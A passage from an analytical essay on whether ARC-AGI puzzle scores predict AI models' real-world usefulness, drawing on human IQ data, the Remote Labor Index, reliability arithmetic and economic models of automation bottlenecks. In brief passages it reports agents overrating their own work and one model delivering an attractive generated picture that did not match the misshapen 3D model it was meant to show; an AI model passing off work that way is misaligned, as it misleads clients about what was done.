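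Flynn pointed out that gains in intelligence on this scale should have produced a cultural renaissance, but he found no sign of one. In later American data, children gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on an abstract task, saying what two things have in common, but only about 4 on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic, which schools spend most of their time teaching.

This counts against a tight link between abstract reasoning and achievement only if the children and the Dutch recruits had really become better at reasoning. Flynn came to think that people had mostly learned to take abstract categories and hypothetical questions seriously, which their grandparents had little reason to do. Chollet would probably be unimpressed by the gains too. He told Patel that he isn't a fan of IQ tests because people can train for them. If he is right, the Flynn effect has the same problem as the scores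 of models that have practised on millions of grids.

It is also hard to know what a matching gain in achievement would look like. Over the same period, economies grew enormously and office work replaced much manual work, and better abstract reasoning may have contributed to both. The lack of a renaissance is therefore weaker evidence than the flat arithmetic scores, which at least come from the same children as the gains.

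### A minimum level and a gradient

All of these studies compare people with other people, while the necessity claim is about systems that might lack the ability. A correlation measures how much performance rises with ability within the group studied, but it is very little evidence of whether there is a minimum level below which nobody could do the work. Reading speed probably doesn't help much in predicting which lawyers win their cases, but that doesn't mean a lawyer could do the job without being able to read.

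Suppose ability runs from 0 to 100, anyone above 20 can do a certain job, and ability beyond that makes no difference. If every employee is above 40, the correlation between ability and performance is zero, even though a system with no ability would fail. Correcting for range restriction wouldn't reveal this, because the formula assumes that the linear relationship among employees continues outside their range, so a correlation of zero stays at zero.

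Studies of employees leave out most people with very low scores. Some never apply, some don't get hired, and others lose the job before they can be studied. Even the lowest-scoring racetrack experts had IQs in the 80s.

People who do badly on ARC puzzles also clearly have some ability to infer rules. A person who can solve one evaluation task in five has about a one-in-three chance of solving none out of five, so a zero in H-ARC doesn't show that the person lacks this ability. The retries are better evidence that people have it. On the evaluation tasks, participants solved 47.8% on the first try and 60.2% within two, although they were told only that their first answer was wrong. Two AI systems from 2024 gained much less from a second guess. One built on GPT-4o went from 38.5% to 42.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple prompt went from 19.3% to 20.7%.

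(One might expect people's wrong answers to be closer to the truth as well, but they weren't. When the grid had the right shape, wrong answers from people and from both AI systems differed from the correct one by about 19% of the grid on average.)

People who fail these puzzles still adapt all the time outside the laboratory. They find another way to work when the road is closed and learn to deal with a new manager. So the weak link between people's puzzle scores and their job performance doesn't show that a system with no ability to adapt could do those jobs. It also doesn't rule out the claim that transformative AI needs that ability, even if it doesn't need to solve the puzzles themselves.

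But this defence makes the puzzles look less informative. If people with low scores adapt well in daily life, either the puzzles are a rather poor measure of the ability to adapt or everyday adaptation doesn't need much of what they measure. Either way, a low score is a weaker reason to expect a model to fail at work. A defender can answer that a test may be good at telling some ability from none but bad at ranking people who all have some. That fits Chollet's view of what passing and failing ARC-AGI-1 mean. If so, it matters a great deal whether a model is at zero or merely below the human average, a distinction missing from most leaderboard arguments.

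The human data count more heavily against the claim that transformative AI needs a certain score. The average person in H-ARC scored below 85% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, so that score can't be the minimum for ordinary work. The data also suggest that once a model is about as good at abstract reasoning as ordinary employees, further improvement in it should make only a modest difference in ordinary jobs. By mid-2025, o3 was roughly at that level on ARC-AGI-1, but employers still couldn't give it full responsibility for most jobs. Either its score overstated its ability, or something else was limiting it, such as memory or access to company information.

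Only AI systems can provide evidence about puzzle-solving ability below the human range. Judging by the models that scored near zero in 2025, routine office work requires very little of this ability, if any. To find out whether harder jobs require a minimum, researchers could give the same months-long job to several models with similar knowledge and memory but different levels of puzzle-solving ability, including some close to zero. If there is a minimum, performance should rise steeply at the low end and then level off. If performance rises only slightly across the whole range, as it seems to among people, the ability is useful for the job but not necessary.

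## Whether puzzle failure predicted limits in real use

Puzzle scores might forecast which AI models will be useful even if useful work doesn't require puzzle-solving. Similarly, shoe size predicts how well schoolchildren read because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, even though reading doesn't require big feet. Among children of the same age, shoe size predicts almost nothing about reading ability.

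The same thing could happen with AI if one advance in training improves both puzzle-solving and work. Take 200 invented models, half of which have had a new kind of reasoning training:

| | Pass the puzzles and can do the job | Pass but can't do the job | Fail but can do the job | Fail and can't do the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the training | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Without it | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |

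Of the 90 models that pass the puzzles, 65 (72%) can do the job, compared with 25 (23%) of the 110 that fail. The puzzle scores would therefore be useful to an employer who knew nothing else about the models, although those 25 show that a model can do the job without passing. The scores would add nothing for an employer who knew which models had received the training, because 80% of the trained models and 10% of the others can do the job, whether or not they pass.

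Puzzle scores stop predicting how useful a model is when something changes one without the other. This can happen when a model practices on grid puzzles, which may raise only its score, or when it gets better tools that help with real work but not with puzzles.

### Forecasts from o3's 3%

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at medium effort, while people averaged 60%. In an online debate that spring, a sceptic took this as strong evidence that AGI would not arrive within five years. The sceptic expected the models of 2027 to be only somewhat better than those of 2025, and recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best available measure of progress. On this view, the models failed the puzzles and were of limited use in practice for the same reason.

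One critic replied that the scores should hardly change anyone's timelines unless they were confident that manipulating abstract shapes is important for much more concrete work, or cared more about some notion of intelligence than about automating office jobs. Another critic thought the models might just not have learned to solve such puzzles yet and could jump to high scores within a generation or two, as models had on other benchmarks.

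The second critic was right about the scores. The best commercial result on ARC-AGI-2 rose from under 10% to over 90% within 15 months of the debate. Progress on the sceptic's preferred measure was therefore far more than "somewhat". The forecast about AGI runs until 2030 and remains open.

The sceptic was more accurate about the models of the time. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Someone who had guessed from o3's puzzle score that AI couldn't yet replace many freelancers would have been right, but the sceptic mistakenly treated this limit in 2025 as a forecast for 2030.

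The sceptic also held that failing ARC-AGI-2 shows a system isn't AGI, while passing is no evidence that it is. That can't be quite right. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being AGI, and any AGI would pass. If one in ten models that aren't AGI would also pass, a pass should raise that chance to about 34%. If nine in ten would, a pass should raise it only to about 5.5%. So a pass is nearly worthless as evidence only if models that fall short of AGI pass almost as easily. In that case, developers will probably build a model that passes long before they build AGI, and one year's failure is very weak evidence of how far away AGI is.

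### ARC-AGI-1 as an early signal

A sudden success may be more informative than a long run of failures. In its December 2025 review, ARC Prize wrote that its benchmark had "pinpointed the arrival" of AI reasoning systems in 2024. The record supports this fairly well. The winning program in the 2024 competition scored about 54% on ARC-AGI-1, after a lot of training specific to the puzzles. A pre-release version of o3 then scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on a different set of 100 tasks. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough at the time, so the claim isn't based only on hindsight.

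Averages over ordinary benchmarks gave a weaker signal. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, ran 15 models on 16,108 questions from 20 common benchmarks. GPT-4o, which answers directly, got 71% right, and the reasoning model o1 got 84%. A reader could easily mistake that 13-point gain for routine progress, although o1 was also earlier and weaker than the o3 preview.

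Use of coding agents grew rapidly in the months after the o3 result, as did Anthropic's revenue. People who concluded from that result that reasoning models would soon matter commercially were right.

The signal was much less useful for telling which models would matter. Claude Opus 4 was far behind o3 on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, yet Anthropic still had that growth. The signal also didn't extend to all kinds of work, since AI agents could still do almost no freelance projects ten months after the o3 preview. One correct prediction is also a small sample, and the later jump on ARC-AGI-2 was just as dramatic but didn't speed up Anthropic's growth.

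It is also doubtful that ARC-AGI-1 measured only abstraction. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside" and "above". Each model had to state its rule as well as produce the output grid. The researchers judged whether the rule used the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or didn't fit them.

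In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by their number codes and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gives the right answer on the test grid, but it depends on the arbitrary numbers that stand for the colours. A person looking at the coloured cells would be unlikely to think of it, and it would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

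At medium effort, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right when given them as text, while people, who saw pictures, got 73.0%. But the best models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did. With pictures, o3's score fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could run Python code. Even then, the models often gave the intended rule but produced the wrong grid, partly because they got its size wrong.

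So a puzzle score can overstate a model's abstraction when the grids come as text and understate it when they come as pictures. This doesn't stop the score from detecting a new kind of model, since reasoning training can help a model find both intended and unintended rules. It does weaken the step from "the score predicted the growth of coding agents" to "coding agents need abstraction". (The classification required some judgment, and the models are from 2025.)

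### Predicting success from a profile of abilities

A single score may predict badly because jobs demand different mixtures of abilities. Zhou and colleagues developed a method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), that takes account of this:

1. GPT-4o reads a question and rates how much it demands on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or above. Five scales cover knowledge, and one covers "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction", which includes working out general rules from concrete examples. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.
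2. The researchers run a model on all the questions. For each scale, they look at questions on which no other demand is higher, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. The levels form its ability profile.
3. A statistical program learns from the model's successes and failures how the demands affect its chances, then estimates its chance on a new question.

Some invented profiles show what this adds to a puzzle score:

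| | Abstraction | Knowledge | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of a model | 2.5 | 4.5 | – |
| Demands of a grid puzzle | 4 | 0 | Failure |
| Demands of a routine contract | 2 | 4 | Success |
| Demands of an unusual merger | 4 | 4 | Failure |

The model's failure on the puzzle is a good reason to expect trouble with the merger, but no reason to expect trouble with the contract. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much abstraction the job requires, which is what the critic in the 2025 debate said was missing.

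ADeLe's predictions are good but far from perfect. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, ADeLe assigns the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time. This falls to 81% for questions from tasks that weren't in its training data and 75% for questions from entirely new benchmarks. Random guessing would score 50%, and so would predicting from a model's average score alone, because the average is the same for every question.

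Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed at a task, including unfamiliar tasks. For pairs of questions, Zhou and colleagues report 88% for GPT-4o and 87% for Llama on familiar tasks, and 85% and 84% on new ones. For comparison, always predicting that GPT-4o would succeed was right 71% of the time.

These figures are for the whole set of ratings, so they don't show that abstraction predicts anything by itself. Abstraction would be hard to isolate with these questions, because those that require a lot of it usually require a lot of logic and self-monitoring too. The predictions for new benchmarks got worse mainly for reasoning models, which now do most of the difficult work. The questions also include few tasks in which a model has to act, look at the result and adapt.

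ADeLe provides some evidence for the shared cause in the example of the 200 models. Models that reason step by step were better at abstraction, logic, arithmetic and understanding people's beliefs, while knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. One change in training seems to have improved several abilities together, and a test of any of them would have shown an improvement.

The method also helps explain why experts disagreed for so long about whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes AI as able to reason "but only to a point". ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 gave such different impressions of o3 for much the same reason.

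### The Remote Labor Index

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard page for the benchmark introduced by Mazeika and colleagues, argues that research benchmarks often test isolated skills and give limited insight into how automation will progress. The index instead uses 240 projects that clients had commissioned, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Freelancers spent an average of 29 hours on each. Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would accept it as at least equally good.

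Several of the models on the leaderboard also have puzzle scores. The top four rows below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026), and the rest come from the November ranking in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Freelance projects completed, out of 240 |
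|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | – | 3 (1.3%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.2% (Pro version) | – | 6 (2.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | 0.50% | 10 (4.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43% | 15 (6.3%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | – | 41 (17.1%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | – | 43 (17.9%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 50 (20.8%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | – | 51 (21.3%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 99 (41.3%) |

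Models with higher puzzle scores generally completed more freelance projects, so the scores predicted the models' ranking reasonably well, but they were a very poor guide to how many projects a model would complete. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve more than two thirds of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which is above the human average, but it completed only ten projects, far short of human-level freelance work.

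The results for ARC-AGI-3 are similar. Astra scored about 145 times as high as GPT-5.5 but completed a little over three times as many projects. That is still a big improvement, but Astra completed one fewer project than Opus 5.5 and only seven more than Fable 5.1. With 240 projects, chance alone can move a score of 20% by about five points in either direction, so the four models between 17% and 21% are too close to rank. The largest jump came later, with Fable 5.2, which completed nearly twice as many projects as any other model.

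Some of the rise since 2025 comes from changes to the test set-up. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave the models stronger software, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the result. The critic helped because agents tend to overrate their own work. These changes should have little effect on how well a model infers rules from coloured grids, which is another reason usefulness and puzzle scores can diverge.

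The models' mistakes in July don't look much like failures of abstraction either. One client wanted a 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen. The models still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

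These jobs require a model to see or hear accurately, operate graphical software and notice when its own work isn't good enough. Something similar happened on a small scale with Beger and colleagues' picture puzzles, where models that had found the right rule still couldn't produce the right grid. Welingelichte Kringen reports that by November, AI did best at audio, logos, advertisements, reports and finding and organizing data. It had the most trouble with projects whose many files must be consistent, such as a building plan or a house model that has to be right from every side.

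According to the same report, AI agents also often failed at programming, which is surprising given how well coding agents do elsewhere. This may be because a freelance coding project includes design and usability, which no test suite checks.

### Reliability and the cost of checking

A model that succeeds on half its tasks is hard to employ. METR's headline time horizons refer to 50% success, but an employer may need 80% or 99%. Suppose a model has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. With a 50% horizon of $H$, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is

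$$p = 2^{-t/H}$$

If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability, roughly what METR measured for Opus 4.6, would have a horizon of just under four hours at 80% and only about ten minutes at 99%. Real models don't have a constant risk, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how a model can look ready for a day's work on a benchmark and still need supervision every few minutes.

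Outside software, models aren't necessarily more reliable on shorter tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, a model's success rate didn't fall as the time a person needed for the task increased. An employer therefore can't use the length of a job to tell whether a model will do it reliably.

This makes checking important. A client who tries AI first pays for the model and the checking every time, but saves the freelancer's fee only when the work is good enough. Trying AI first pays off if

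$$\text{chance of success} \times \text{freelancer's fee} > \text{cost of the AI} + \text{cost of checking}$$

In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If Fable 5.2 used the full $150 and the client spent $30 worth of time checking the result, each attempt would cost $180. With a 41.3% chance of success, AI would be worth trying only for projects priced above about $435. The median project in the index cost $200, so the client would spend $180 to save about $83 on average. An 80% chance of success would lower the threshold to $225. The calculation ignores partly useful results, and many attempts will cost less than the $150 limit, but it shows why large gains in ability can have little effect on use until a model becomes reliable or cheap.

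Clients can't rely on another model to check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about how much work from earlier models was acceptable. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.3%. Even if the judge accepted every project that people did, about two thirds of the projects it accepted were ones that people rejected. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI agents are still bad at operating 3D software.

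The index also can't show whether a model learns on the job. Each project comes with a brief and the necessary files, and none involves talking with the client or lasts for months. A human designer who has made five logos for the same company knows what the owner likes, but a model that starts each project from scratch repeats its mistakes unless somebody records the lessons for it.

Defenders of the necessity claim have a reasonable point here, because learning from a few corrections is close to what abstraction puzzles are meant to test. Memory could also be the obstacle, as it partly was for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. But a game lasts minutes, and a model that can learn its rules may still be unable to learn an employer's preferences over six months.

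### The freelance market before and after September 2026

Customers had started to replace some freelancers with AI before models could do either the puzzles or the projects well. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a count of more than 2.2 million projects posted in 2025 on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

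People can lose work to a model long before it can match them. Neither puzzle scores nor the Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent completed six projects in October 2025, would have predicted such losses. The index compares AI work with a professional's, but a client who wants a short product description may accept something worse if it is free and arrives in a minute. The client would read the text before using it anyway, so checking it adds little effort.

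The figures don't show how much of the decline AI caused. In the first half of 2026, the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3%, but the whole market fell by 19.1%, and clients may have posted less for many reasons. The steeper fall in entry-level projects fits the effect expected from AI, but firms short of money might also cut small, simple jobs first.

AI also created some freelance work. Huxiu reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% over the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both findings can be true if these contracts pay less than they used to but still more than other work. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from the idea that AI brings freelancers new business, so their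 more favourable finding deserves some caution.

There isn't yet much evidence of what the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores changed. The OpenAI study appeared ten weeks after Astra's release, and by 20 November Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks AI models, was reporting on Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Businesses rarely redesign their work that quickly, and few will have used one model long enough to compare it properly with the previous one.

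Tests of professional work give an earlier indication, and scores on them have not jumped as puzzle scores have. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long tasks from 55 sub-industries, all with verifiable results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 99% on ARC-AGI-3, came first but passed only 45.9% of the tasks. The next five models, from four companies, passed between 41% and 43.4%, so six tasks separated first place from sixth. Now that several models have nearly perfect puzzle scores, those scores can no longer predict which of these models will do professional work better, or explain why they all fail more than half the tasks.

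## How much one missing ability can hold back an economy

An AI system that can't do part of a job may still do the rest very cheaply. Suppose AI could do every task except a share $h$ that requires real adaptation to something new. In standard economic models, the most that AI could add to output ranges from a small gain to no limit, depending on $h$, on what displaced workers do next, and on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

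### Output when some tasks stay slow

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily people switch between tasks when their relative prices change. With an elasticity of 0.5, if writing code becomes 10% cheaper relative to deciding what to build, companies buy only about 5% more code relative to decisions. Economists call such tasks complements, since extra code is of little use until someone has decided what it should do.

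Set the output of every task to 1 at the start. AI then multiplies the output of the tasks it can do by $s$, while people carry on with the rest as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{s}}$$

With $h = 0.1$ and $s = 10$, this gives $1/(0.1 + 0.09)$, or about 5.3. As $s$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and output approaches $1/h$. So however good AI becomes at 90% of the work, it can't raise output more than tenfold. With $h = 0.7$ the limit is only 1.4, and a tenfold improvement in the other tasks already brings output close to that limit.

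The share $h$ measures spending on the tasks, not the number of tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper, Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use spending shares to calculate some extreme cases. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so at an elasticity of 0.5, infinite productivity in making software would raise output by only about 2%. If AI became infinitely productive at everything a remote worker can do on a computer, which they put at a third of output, output would rise by 50%. At an elasticity of 0.3, which they prefer, that gain would be just under 20%.

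The slow tasks also take up a growing share of the economy's spending. In the example with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 10$, their share rises from 10% to 53% because everything else has become so cheap. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Someone who measured $h$ after AI had spread would therefore greatly overestimate how much of the original economy AI couldn't do.

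### What the displaced workers do next

The limits so far apply if people produce nothing once AI takes over their work. Suppose instead that they all move to the remaining tasks and are as good at them as the people already there. With $h = 0.1$, each remaining task then has ten times as many workers and produces ten times as much, so the limit rises from 10 to 100. In general, each remaining task gets $1/h$ times as many workers, and the limit becomes $1/h^2$.

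| Total output (start = 1), elasticity 0.5 | AI multiplies its tasks by 10 | By 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h = 0.1$, displaced workers idle | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| $h = 0.1$, all move to remaining tasks | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| $h = 0.7$, displaced workers idle | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| $h = 0.7$, all move to remaining tasks | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, includes both extremes. By default, workers move freely, which according to the paper may give an aggressive estimate of how fast AI affects the economy. If only half of the displaced workers moved, the limit for $h = 0.1$ would be 55.

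Workers could move into some of the remaining tasks more easily than others. Most people adapt to new situations in daily life, so a former bookkeeper could probably learn to sort out customers' unusual problems, but she couldn't quickly replace a surgeon or a physicist. If the remaining tasks require both adaptation and years of specialist training, the economy could stay close to the lower limit for a long time.

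The same point applies to Jones and Tonetti's result for cognitive work, because their calculation assumes that everyone whose work AI takes over stays idle. If these people instead doubled the amount of labour in the remaining human jobs, the same model would give a gain of about 48% at an elasticity of 0.3. That is well over twice the original figure, though still too small to be an industrial revolution.

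### When tasks can replace one another

At other elasticities below 1, the limit with idle workers is

$$\left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity. If all the displaced workers move, the exponent becomes $1/(1-\sigma)$.

| Elasticity | $h = 0.1$, idle | $h = 0.1$, all move | $h = 0.7$, idle | $h = 0.7$, all move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
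| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The limit disappears when people are willing enough to substitute cheap goods and services for scarce ones. For example, a company might accept a standard contract that costs almost nothing instead of paying a lawyer to draft an unusual one. If buyers throughout the economy did this, a shortage of lawyers who can handle unusual cases would matter much less.

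Even without a limit on output, a boom isn't guaranteed. At an elasticity of exactly 1, total output with idle workers is $s^{1-h}$, so with $h = 0.7$, a thousandfold improvement in everything AI can do would raise it only about eightfold.

There is fairly good evidence that the elasticity is below 1. Researchers have mostly estimated it between capital and labour, and Jones and Tonetti cite a pooled estimate of 0.3 and individual studies between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures, because the capital-labour estimates include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also note that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%, even though the economy's computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other things, we would expect that share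 to have risen.

The limit depends heavily on the exact elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. If the same range applied to tasks, the limit for $h = 0.1$ with idle workers would lie between 6.6 and nearly five million. All of these estimates also come from economies in which people still did a large share of the work, and the elasticity could be quite different once they did only a tenth of it. The formula is useful for seeing what an argument assumes, but not for forecasting output.

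### A one-time rise and lasting growth

Even a tenfold increase in output can be what economists call a level effect, in which output rises to a new level and then grows no faster than before. If the rise took 20 years, it would add about 12 percentage points to annual growth during that time. A growth effect raises the growth rate permanently, or at least for a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the level effect of partial automation could be very large despite bottlenecks. A hundredfold rise would surely count as transformative by Karnofsky's standard even if growth then returned to normal, whereas a 40% rise would not.

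Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines never learn to do 5% of tasks. Infinite productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6 if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, or by 20 if it is 0.5. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as people get better at the last 5%, and the paper assumes they improve by 0.5% a year. Work that people may go on doing for decades, they suggest, includes helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building.

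Growth can continue if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) presents an early model of AI with "weak links", essential tasks whose scarcity limits total output. They concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. But in their model, if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the economy can grow steadily forever, because the same workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, taking over 1% of the remaining tasks each year raises the $1/h^2$ limit by about 2% a year.

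Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while existing machines improved as they actually did, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. (Productivity growth here means growth in output that additional capital and labour don't explain.) The estimate depends on how quickly automation spread, which they measured by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over by which year. If automation spread half as fast as they assume, the minimum gap between the rates at which machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, leaving almost no evidence that machines improve faster.

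Their simulations show how much the pace of automation matters:

| How fast machines improve | Growth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As in American business since 1950 | 2% a year, rising to 2.5% by 2075 | Incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend |
| As in the computer industry, in every sector | 4.2% a year, rising to nearly 10% by 2040 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people |

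(Both simulations also let automation speed up research. Infinite income only means that the model has stopped describing a possible world.)

In the slower simulation, the results look the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never learn 3% of them. A small permanent gap in AI's abilities would therefore be a poor reason to expect little growth over the next few decades. It would matter much more if the need for adaptation kept machines out of new kinds of work from the start.

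Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. He notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), finds this persuasive and points out that Jones accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

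Others expect faster automation of the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues allows runaway growth even with bottlenecks, if automation advances quickly enough.

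The bottleneck gives people a reason to remove it. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), pointed out that higher productivity in one set of tasks almost necessarily makes the remaining tasks more valuable. A company that could automate the remaining tasks would then earn far more from doing so than before. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) has a similar result in a model where machines improve by collecting data. When tasks are complements, investment flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading.

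This is a good reason not to treat $h$ as fixed, but it applies less well to the tasks that the argument from novelty is about, which involve situations that haven't happened yet. Investors can't buy data on those situations, though they can buy it for a rare type of repair that mechanics do a thousand times a year.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the next decade

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared in 2024, Daron Acemoglu makes the best-known low forecast without relying on weak links. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects, weighted by their cost, by the average saving on each. To take invented numbers, if AI affected 5% of tasks and made them 13% cheaper, productivity would rise by about 0.65%. His own estimate is an increase of at most 0.66% over ten years.

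For changes this small, the elasticity hardly matters. In the bottleneck formula, a 1% improvement in 90% of tasks raises total output by about 0.9%, as it would at any other elasticity. Acemoglu's figure is low because he expects AI to affect few tasks and save little on each over the decade.

He thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. MIT Sloan explains that in an easy task, the action leads straight to the outcome and success is easy to measure. In a hard task, such as its example of diagnosing a persistent cough, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of whether it was right.

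These hard tasks overlap only partly with tasks that require adapting to novelty. Persistent coughs are familiar to doctors but hard to diagnose, because they can have many causes and the patient may get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the treatment. This difficulty is closer to the lack of a verifier than to a lack of abstraction. Acemoglu could be right about hard tasks even if AI were excellent at solving unfamiliar puzzles, so we can't infer $h$ from his estimate.

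Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices in 2024. They estimated, as Jones and Tonetti report, that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 7% over a decade, which is roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. All three economists were writing before coding agents could do anything like the Bun port, so some caution about their inputs is reasonable. But an extra 7% in ten years would still be an ordinary technological success, far smaller than the changes in the more dramatic simulations.

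### Attempts to estimate the share

Studies of which abilities different jobs need could be a starting point for estimating $h$. In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) linked 59 work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, linked those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks, and then scored 119 occupations. They found that one of the abilities, "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction", was highly relevant in most occupations.

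That finding can't be converted into a share of work. The scores of the 14 abilities add up to 1 within each occupation, so they show only each ability's importance relative to the others. An occupation that needs many abilities, such as doctor, gets a lower score for each of them than an occupation that needs only two.

The scores also depend on judgment. Six annotators chose the abilities they considered absolutely necessary for each task, and an ability counted if at least two of them chose it. The paper lists the votes for seven of the tasks. Abstraction received one vote each for advanced mathematics, resolving conflicts and teaching, so it didn't count as necessary for any of the seven. It would have counted for those three if one vote had been enough.

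O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, rates jobs on inductive reasoning, which it defines as combining pieces of information to form general rules or conclusions. This is quite close to what a grid puzzle requires. Each rating is the average of eight analysts' judgments. According to Singulariki's *Inductive Reasoning*, an unofficial tabulation, inductive reasoning is important in 746 of 894 occupations, or 83%. The same site lists deductive reasoning, the ability to apply general rules to specific problems, as important in 802. Because both abilities are rated important in more than four fifths of occupations, the ratings do little to distinguish jobs that need adaptation from jobs that mostly apply known rules.

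Setting $h$ at 83% would be a mistake, because an ability can be important to a job without being necessary for most of the work in it. Suppose all occupations have equal weight in the economy. The ratings are compatible with those 83% needing inductive reasoning in a tenth of their work, which would make $h$ about 8% and the limit 12 at an elasticity of 0.5 with idle workers. They are also compatible with those occupations needing it in half of their work, which would make $h$ about 42% and the limit 2.4.

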